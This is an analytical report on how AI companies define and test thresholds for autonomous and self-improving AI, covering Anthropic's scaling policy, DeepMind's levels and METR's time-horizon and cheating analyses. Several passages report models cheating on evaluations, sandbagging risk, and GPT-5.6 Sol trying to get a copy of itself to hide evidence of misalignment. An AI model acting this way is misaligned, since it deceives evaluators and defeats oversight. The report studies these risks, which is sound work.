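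Version 3.1 still had a problem, because it compared actual progress only with the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and that expected rate can fall. For example, effective scale might have been growing ninefold a year, and a shortage of chips and easy discoveries might now cut this to threefold if people were working alone. If AI did much of the research and kept growth at ninefold, one year would bring as much growth as two years of people working alone (3 × 3 = 9). That doubling would satisfy the first part of the version 3.1 test even though progress was no faster than the year before.

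Anthropic decided in July that this should not count. Under version 3.4, progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress the company has observed without significant AI contributions, measured over at least three model generations. In the example, effective scale would have to grow about 81-fold. Anthropic made the change because it wants the threshold to capture the start of *recursive self-improvement*, where AI speeds up AI research and the resulting better AI speeds it up further. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may well continue without accelerating.

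The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the revised threshold would miss a problem in the example. People may already have lost their grasp of research that AI mostly does, which would give a safety team good reason to want stricter oversight. The threshold would not detect this because it now measures whether progress is speeding up and considers AI's role only afterwards. Version 3.4 is also slightly harder to meet in another respect. Continuing the trend must now seem "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could".

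The condition is easy to meet in one respect, because Anthropic needs only to "observe or expect" the doubling, and it need only be plausible that automation is a substantial cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company used this latitude on 10 November, when it declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. But Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Both comparisons depend on estimating how fast AI would improve without AI's help, which no company can now test on itself.

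### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had an autonomy level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, the company soon replaced its autonomy threshold with others. The February 2025 version kept levels for machine-learning research and added two for *instrumental reasoning*, a model's ability to work out that deceiving or evading its overseers would serve its goals.

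In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the acceleration level for machine-learning research when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. The February version gave doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example. Comparing against a fixed period avoids Anthropic's difficulty of estimating progress without AI, but the comparison becomes less informative as the period recedes, because a change in chip supply could also double the rate. A model reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a roughly comparable total cost. Anthropic's condition covers its entire research staff and allows five times the cost, so a model could meet either company's condition first. A model slightly too expensive for Google's level might meet Anthropic's, while one that could replace any single team but could not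 coordinate them all might meet only Google's.

Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection against theft at the automation level than at the other level, because a thief could use such a model to do the work of a whole research department. It also requires a *safety case*, an argument that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level, before external deployment. For the research levels, it extended this requirement to large internal deployments, since a model that automates research is dangerous mainly when its developer uses it.

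Google DeepMind places a model at instrumental reasoning level 1 when it is aware enough of its situation, and stealthy enough, that without further safeguards the company could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The response is automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. At level 2, the model could significantly undermine human control even under that monitoring, and the company has not settled on a response beyond further research. Because the levels depend on which safeguards still work, a better monitoring method could move a model from level 2 to level 1 without any change to the model.

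Google DeepMind updated its levels in April 2026, so the wording of 2025 is part of their history.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in February 2025, and xAI published its Risk Management Framework that August. These four frameworks cover autonomy in less detail than the three larger ones, and in quite different ways. The table describes the 2025 versions.

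| Company | Threshold closest to autonomy | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | None for autonomy itself; a cyber threshold covers fully automated attacks on well-protected corporate networks | Limit access and withhold release at the high level; stop development at the critical level |
| Microsoft | "Advanced autonomy", meaning expert-level tasks completed without help, including AI research | Further review and safeguards before deployment at the high and critical levels; pause if the company cannot reduce the risk enough |
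| Amazon | Full automation of the research, development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks | No deployment without appropriate safeguards |
| xAI | Loss of control, measured partly by how often a model lies on a benchmark called MASK | Keep the rate of dishonesty below one in two before deployment |

Meta treats autonomy as a feature of particular attacks. A model that could run an attack from start to finish would cross the cyber threshold, but one that only automated AI research would not. Microsoft kept a broad autonomy category much like OpenAI's from 2023. xAI's numerical threshold is the easiest in the table to check, but it is a poor proxy for loss of control because a model that lies 45 per cent of the time passes, and an honest model might still be able to evade its overseers.

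METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* treats conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development as separate elements. The distinction matters because a commitment about deployment, such as Amazon's in the table, comes too late for a danger that arises while a model is working inside the company. Meta and Microsoft promise to stop development in some circumstances, as OpenAI does at its Critical level. Anthropic used to make a general promise to stop development but now makes it only under certain conditions.

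### Anthropic's own plans and its advice to the industry

Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has listed two responses to each threshold: what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". The next table gives both responses for the two autonomy thresholds in version 3.4.

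| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Describe the models' capabilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research and development | Ambitious security research; logs of all critical AI development, which AI analyses for threats; alignment assessments; better internal attempts to defeat safeguards; Risk Reports with outside review | A strong argument that users, thieves, company insiders and the models themselves will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |

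For the sabotage threshold, Anthropic's own plan is fairly close to its recommendation for developers, which it expects to meet continually. The gap is much wider for the automated research threshold. Anthropic recommends security that can withstand even teams backed by leading states, which would probably mean something like SL4, the second-highest security level in a scheme by the research institute RAND. It also recommends controls that would stop a company's own chief executive from misusing a model. Because AI systems may by then be doing much of the risk assessment, it says developers should consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic plans research towards better security but does not guarantee that it will meet any of these standards.

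Anthropic's main remaining duty is to publish *Risk Reports* every three to six months. Each report assesses the risk from Anthropic's models, discusses whether they have crossed a threshold, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rival models would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another governing body, must also approve the decision.

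Anthropic must get an outside review of any report that is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A redaction is significant if an outsider reading the public version could not tell whether to agree with the report's conclusions. The Trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a nearly unredacted version of the report. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

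These reviewers can disagree in public, but the policy gives them no power to stop a model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risks were low but disputed whether the models were still below the threshold. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

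The definition of "highly capable" does not fit the acceleration condition very well, because a model is supposed to cross the threshold, whereas acceleration describes the pace of research across a company. According to Zinner, the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the November announcement, states that this model had not met the threshold. If Anthropic as a whole has crossed it but no existing model has, it is unclear whether the compulsory review applies yet.

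An appendix preserves a conditional form of the old promise to pause. It covers two situations:

- Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
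- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

In a third situation, where a competitor has adopted a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort but not necessarily to delay.

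### The debate over version 3

In explaining version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said the original policy had partly succeeded. It had pushed the company to build better safeguards against biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would produce agreement about the danger and lead governments to act, and this mostly did not happen.

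Part of the problem was what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity", in which models came close enough to a threshold that the company could neither prove nor rule out that they had crossed it. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. But uncertain evidence was a weak basis for asking competitors and governments to do the same, at a time when American politics was shifting towards competitiveness and growth.

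The more fundamental reason was that one company might be unable to provide some of the later safeguards. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that SL5, RAND's highest security standard, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to satisfy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. If Anthropic instead paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen.

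The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He credits the company for announcing the policy change in advance, but says the change made trust and coordination harder, both between AI companies and with governments, because others now have less reason to believe a developer's commitments. He also reports the opposing view of Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change and maintains that specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that aspirational goals work better.

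In a second post under the same title, thezvi describes version 3.0 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He writes that Anthropic can change it at any time and that its central standard, a "strong argument", mainly has to satisfy Anthropic itself. He also argues that if the industry-wide recommendations describe what safety requires, then by Anthropic's own account, doing less is not enough. He cites the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who would see Anthropic's failure to match the recommendations, at least while it is ahead, as a sign that voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

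GovAI takes a middle position. It would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it will not keep, but worries that other developers could use Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own commitments.

Anthropic's argument about competition is good when rivals are close behind and careless. It does not justify continuing when Anthropic has a long lead, as Anthropic accepts in the appendix. The weakness of the appendix is its burden of proof. Anthropic must delay only if it has "clear evidence" about what its competitors will soon develop, and it admits that in many cases it will not know enough to tell. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so ordinary uncertainty will usually keep the commitment from applying. The old policy put the burden on Anthropic to show that its safeguards were adequate before it could proceed.

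Anthropic's public goals partly answer the criticism that nothing binds the company. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to do so. It had only moderate confidence of succeeding by January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October. Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result, but outsiders can at least compare the announcement with the goal's original wording and date.

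Anthropic's conduct in late 2026 is stronger evidence. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Such delays are expensive for a company that had gone public in November. Sceptics had expected some effort from Anthropic, thezvi wrote, "but nothing that would much interfere with business plans".

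However, the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommended, and version 3.4 of the policy does not set its length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists Anthropic's measures as voluntary actions, separately from his proposals for legislation. The policy similarly separates Anthropic's current practice from its recommendations. Anthropic writes that the recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Under the current version, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still decide both.

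## How evaluations decide whether a threshold has been reached

To find out whether one of Anthropic's models has crossed a threshold, testers first have to turn the threshold's wording into something they can measure. They usually start from a *threat model*, the chain of events through which a capability would cause harm. They choose a task or measurement as a proxy for the capability, set a pass mark, and try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called *elicitation*. Experts then interpret the results, and Anthropic's executives decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

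### One threshold from wording to verdict

Anthropic's acceleration condition, whose threat model is recursive self-improvement, is a convenient example because its cut-off is a number. AI progress must be twice as fast as during the company's fastest sustained period of progress without much help from AI, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause.

Nobody can measure the progress of AI capabilities directly, so Anthropic uses a proxy called the AECI. This is its version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic measures the pace of progress by the slope of this index over time, and the threshold is reached when the slope is twice as steep as before.

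In the policy's example, doubling the pace turns 9-fold yearly growth in effective scale into 81-fold growth. More generally, a year at *m* times the normal pace multiplies effective scale by 9^*m*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated *m* at 1.9 for the year since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective scale, an *m* of 1.9 means about 65-fold growth in a year, and the interval runs from 27-fold to about 470-fold, a range that easily includes the 81-fold threshold.

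The estimate also depends on which models the testers include. It was about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document and rose to 1.9 after METR added recent models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic also gave METR sample test tasks and records of how much its agents had spent on them, which helps establish whether the models had enough resources to perform at their best.

The second half of the condition, the cause, needs more judgement. METR held about 15 interviews with staff and examined data on computing power, algorithms and headcount. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It attributed most of the current speed-up to AI but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Overall, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it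 would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. That range is wider than the confidence interval because it also accounts for doubts about the proxy.

In August, Anthropic publicly concluded that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of that report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure was plausibly higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). However, Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its review of the August report, METR wrote that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

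Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the study's published version as showing that the threshold had been crossed. She works at METR but took no part in the study. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The sharp cut-off did little to settle the disagreement, because a measurement with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

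Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to verify, but argues, in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable when the danger is acceleration itself, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the part of the verdict that cannot be decided from numbers.

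### What sets off a round of testing

A release is the most familiar trigger for an evaluation. METR assessed GPT-5 before OpenAI released it. A jump in capability can also be a trigger. After Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a report on sabotage risks for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Anthropic's first policy also required new tests every three months. One round in 2024 finished three days late because the testers were improving their elicitation, and the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

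Release is a poor trigger for evaluating a model's ability to automate research, because a model can speed up research inside the company without being released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026. A time limit between evaluations covers internal models too, but it gives less protection as progress speeds up. If capabilities improve twice as fast, a six-month interval allows as much change as a year did before. A capability trigger avoids both problems, but the developer needs a quick measurement, such as training compute or a few benchmarks, to know when the more demanding tests are due.

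Under Anthropic's original policy, evaluations were also supposed to give warning early enough to leave a sixfold buffer in scale before the danger, so that models could grow between tests. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It relied instead on past observations and rough predictions, which it thought carried little risk while capabilities rose smoothly with scale.

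### Why ruling out is easier than confirming

A *rule-out evaluation* tests for an ability that a model would need to reach the threshold. If the model fails, and the testers tried hard enough to help it succeed, that is strong evidence that it has not reached the threshold. Passing is much weaker evidence that it has, because the model may lack some other ability that the threshold requires.

RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, applies this approach to autonomous replication. It divides the threat into obtaining a model's weights, running them on other computers, acquiring money and other resources, and staying in operation. The institute wrote 20 families of tasks covering these stages and tested five models. Given ten attempts at a task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the families,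 and in 9 when only the hardest versions counted. Models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running reliably. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

Allowing ten attempts makes the test lenient. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which passes 50 per cent when *p* is only 6.7 per cent. This leniency is appropriate for ruling out a danger, because a model that still fails is probably incapable. But passing would not prove that a model can replicate. Even a model that completed each of the four stages half the time would complete all four in a row only about 6 per cent of the time, if the stages were independent.

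To fully confirm that a model can replicate autonomously, testers would have to let it copy itself to real servers, pay for them with real money and resist being shut down. That would be dangerous and, in some places, illegal. Confirming that a model can automate AI research is less dangerous but takes much longer, because the model would have to do months of research that people would otherwise have done.

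A rule-out works only if the tested ability is really necessary. A model that cannot pass a bank's identity check, for example, might use a stolen account instead. Rule-outs also stop being useful once models pass the tests. The institute reported in December 2025 that two leading models succeeded in more than 60 per cent of its self-replication tests, compared with about 5 per cent for the models of 2023, although it still thought replication was unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Anthropic similarly wrote in February 2026 that confidently ruling out its former threshold for automating entry-level research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

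### METR's time horizon

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known general measure of what a model can do unaided. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this length is the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the model runs.

No single benchmark was easy enough for the oldest models and hard enough for the newest, so METR combined three. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that one consists of 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, while another has problems designed to take an expert eight hours. Timing people on each task puts all the tasks on a common scale.

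METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(*h*/*t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls with each doubling of task length. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero, so the probability is one half.

Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 240 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. Its probability of completing an eight-hour task, one doubling beyond the horizon, is 1/(1 + e^0.6), or about 35 per cent. Its 80 per cent horizon is the task length *t*, in minutes, at which the odds of success are 0.8/0.2 = 4. This gives 0.6 × log₂(240/*t*) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386, so log₂(240/*t*) ≈ 2.31 and *t* ≈ 240/2^2.31, or about 48 minutes. For 99 per cent reliability, the same curve gives a little over one minute.

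A threshold that used time horizons would have to specify a success rate, since the same model has a time horizon of four hours at 50 per cent and 48 minutes at 80 per cent. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* considers the 80 per cent figure more useful for deciding how much work to give an agent without review. The 50 per cent figure may suit a research threshold better, because an AI company can run many attempts at an experiment and discard the failures.

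When a model is far below a threshold, even an imprecise estimate of its time horizon can be enough to judge that it hasn't reached it. METR estimated the 50 per cent horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The whole interval fitted the existing trend, and METR had already judged that further incremental development of this kind was unlikely to create risks from automated research or from models replicating outside human control. It therefore classed the new model as a low-risk improvement.

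### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

METR (2026) faced a harder case in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check.

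The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

None of the three ways to score cheating is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting cheating as success overestimates it, because a model cannot steal an answer key for research questions that nobody has answered. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Scoring is harder still for a threshold about loss of control, because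 finding a way around the rules of an environment is itself one of the relevant abilities.

METR did not consider any of the numbers robust, but it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest estimate put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR does not appear to have published a time horizon for a newer model, and its autumn study of Anthropic relied mainly on the benchmark index.

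### Tests of research engineering

METR's RE-Bench, released in November 2024, compares models with people on the work of an AI research engineer. Each of its seven open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip, has a score that can keep improving. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts and gave AI agents the same problems and computers.

Whether the agents or the experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With a total of two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and at 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents tried ideas very quickly but gained less from additional time. A developer that had set the pass mark at human performance could have reported either a pass or a failure, depending on the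 time limit it chose. The models in that study are now two years old, so its scores don't show how current models would perform. But any test that compares AI with people involves the same choice of time limit.

Later tests cover other parts of research. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from succeeding about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark 15 months later, meaning they scored too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. Much original research requires reproducing results, so while models failed CORE-Bench, it was useful for ruling out the ability to do that research. A high score is little evidence that a model can choose a question worth studying.

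Anthropic has tried to measure that kind of judgement by comparing the next step a model proposes in a research session with the step a person chose. According to gentic.news, the best model's proposal was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This test is closer to what the research threshold covers than rerunning someone else's code is. However, a series of good next steps does not necessarily make a good research programme, and the test needs a judge who can recognise the better step.

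### Asking the staff

Developers also ask their employees how much AI helps them. Surveys cost almost nothing and can cover parts of real work that no benchmark represents. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview roughly quadrupled their output. By the autumn, users of the company's best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

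Individual productivity can rise 12-fold while the pace of progress only doubles. Suppose staff work takes up 55 per cent of the time needed for a research result and waiting for experiments to run takes up the other 45 per cent. If AI speeds up the staff work 12-fold and leaves the waiting unchanged, the total time falls to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half. The employees may also be wrong about how productive they would be without AI, because none of them has done the same work both with and without it.

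METR found large errors of this kind in a 2025 randomised trial. Sixteen experienced software developers worked on real tasks, and AI tools were allowed on only some of them. The developers believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer when using them. Models have improved greatly since, so the slowdown may well be gone, but people may still misjudge the effect.

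Anthropic cited a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report as evidence about automated research. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the survey results provided little evidence about the level of risk. The problems included the sample size and the granularity and framing of the questions. For instance, a question about whether a model can replace a researcher could miss a model that makes every researcher much faster. METR also objected that the report's overall argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR repeated these criticisms in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make.

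By November, METR considered survey and interview results consistent with a doubling of progress but difficult to interpret, which seems right. If respondents' errors stay roughly constant, a rise in their estimates from fourfold to twelvefold within months probably reflects better models, but neither estimate can be compared directly with a pass mark of 2.

### Anthropic's index of automated research

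In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which is based on records of work rather than opinions about it. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rated its research and development work by examining Slack messages and other internal documents. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

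By this measure Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The absence of AL5 work is fairly good evidence that Anthropic could not yet replace all its researchers, which is the other way to meet its research threshold. But a company might keep people involved in work that a model could finish alone, so the index measures how autonomously the models work in practice and only indirectly what they could do.

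The jump from under 1 to 26 per cent also depends partly on where the scale puts its boundary. "Large portions" of a task and "most" of a task can be nearly the same amount, and the difference between close direction and supervision is equally gradual. If a quarter of the tasks were just below AL4 in February, a small improvement could have moved them all above it. The index also does not directly measure speed, since research that Claude leads could still wait weeks for computing time.

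In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. This saves people a lot of reading, but a model might overrate AI's contributions or miss decisions that people made in conversation. Updating the rater could also change the results even if the work stayed the same. The most serious risk is that a misaligned model might understate how much it does, since the ratings are supposed to help people keep track of the models. Human reviewers could test for ordinary bias by rating a random sample of the same records without seeing the model's scores. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company, with access to its data, and monitor the index.

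### Elicitation gaps and evaluation awareness

Failing a test shows that a model lacks a capability only if the model would have passed with that capability. A capable model can fail if evaluators elicit its abilities poorly. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques. These included *chain-of-thought* prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers, and *best-of-N* sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the best.

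The number of attempts a model is allowed can change the verdict. A model that solves a problem in 20 per cent of attempts fails a test with a pass mark of 50 per cent. Given ten independent attempts and a reliable way of recognising the right answer, it succeeds about 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8^10). Anthropic replied that it had disclosed the limitations internally, that the risk of serious under-elicitation was low, and that it now tracked such gaps systematically. This reply is plausible for models well below a threshold, where even a generous correction would not change the result, but it would be much less reassuring for a model near one.

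A model can also cause underestimation if it recognises that it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. It could deliberately do worse on dangerous tasks, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. METR saw substantial reasoning about the test environment when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, though this is not in itself evidence that the model failed deliberately.

Testers look for deliberate failure mainly by reading a model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR determine that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to reveal anything that might have made the results misleading. Reading the reasoning only works if models write down what they are actually doing. OpenAI therefore avoids training its models against their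 reasoning, since a model penalised for writing down bad intentions might learn to omit them.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating somewhat reassuring, reasoning that if testers and OpenAI's monitoring could catch it, they would probably also catch more serious behaviour, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR also said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment.

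This reasoning could make every result alarming, because visible misbehaviour counts against a model and good behaviour counts as possible concealment. METR's solution is to give testers access to more than the finished model. If testers could see how training had changed the model's behaviour, they would have some basis for judging whether it had become safer or only better at hiding misbehaviour, which a conventional pre-release test cannot give them.

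### Saturated tests and lower bounds

Estimating a model's time horizon requires some tasks that the model can do and others that it cannot. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, so the estimate of its time horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide even though METR had just increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been real or a statistical artefact. Adding longer tasks is expensive because a skilled person has to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes a human.

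Lee raises a further problem that harder tasks would not solve. Benchmarks use self-contained tasks with results that are easy to check, but people at work often have to find out what needs doing, deal with colleagues and adjust when goals change. A model can therefore score near the maximum on a test without being able to do the job the test represents.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends a measure that is harder to saturate, *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. The logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next piece rose from about 37 per cent to 40 per cent and then to more than 45 per cent. These small changes have accompanied very large gains in ability.

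That helps with tracking progress but makes thresholds difficult to set. OpenAI says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity, so a developer would not know where to put the cut-off for automated research. Perplexity also mainly reflects the first stage of training, and developers could compare their results only if they used the same texts.

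Developers more often report a saturated test's result as a lower bound. Anthropic, for example, cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. thezvi reports that Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 5.5 similarly estimated a research speed-up of at least 1.5. A lower bound is more honest than a precise figure that the test cannot support. It also answers the objection about poor elicitation, since better elicitation could only raise the number.

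But a lower bound below the threshold doesn't show whether a model has crossed it. A speed-up of at least 1.5 could be 1.6 or 3, and only 3 would cross Anthropic's threshold. To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer needs an upper bound, which requires a test that the model fails despite the testers' best efforts to get it to pass.

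## What developers do when a model is close to a threshold

If tests show only the least a model can do, they can't establish that it is below a threshold, but its developer still has to decide whether to apply the safeguards required for models that cross it. Developers have responded in five ways: treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold, acting at an earlier warning level, taking on a less demanding obligation, judging the evidence as a whole, or rewriting the threshold. Anthropic has used all five.

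### Five responses to a borderline result

*Precautionary classification* means treating a model as having crossed a threshold because the developer cannot rule out that it has. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Opus 4 was the company's first model to trigger ASL-3 protections, after evaluators found that it might be able to help novices build biological weapons.

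A *warning level* is an extra threshold, set at a lower capability, where the developer mainly has to prepare. The High level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is partly a warning level. OpenAI calls it an "earlier milestone", by which the company must have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at the Critical level. It can also be unclear whether a model has reached a warning level, but mistakes there usually do less harm, because a developer that reacts too soon has only prepared early.

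A developer can also meet some of the requirements that would apply if a model crossed a threshold, without concluding that it has. The best-documented example is Anthropic's *sabotage risk reports*, in which the company argues that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through its own actions.

Overall judgement is useful when test results conflict, but outsiders cannot easily predict or check it. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* discusses Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 was below its threshold for novel biological weapons. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the test submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees with the decision but wants to know what number would have changed it.

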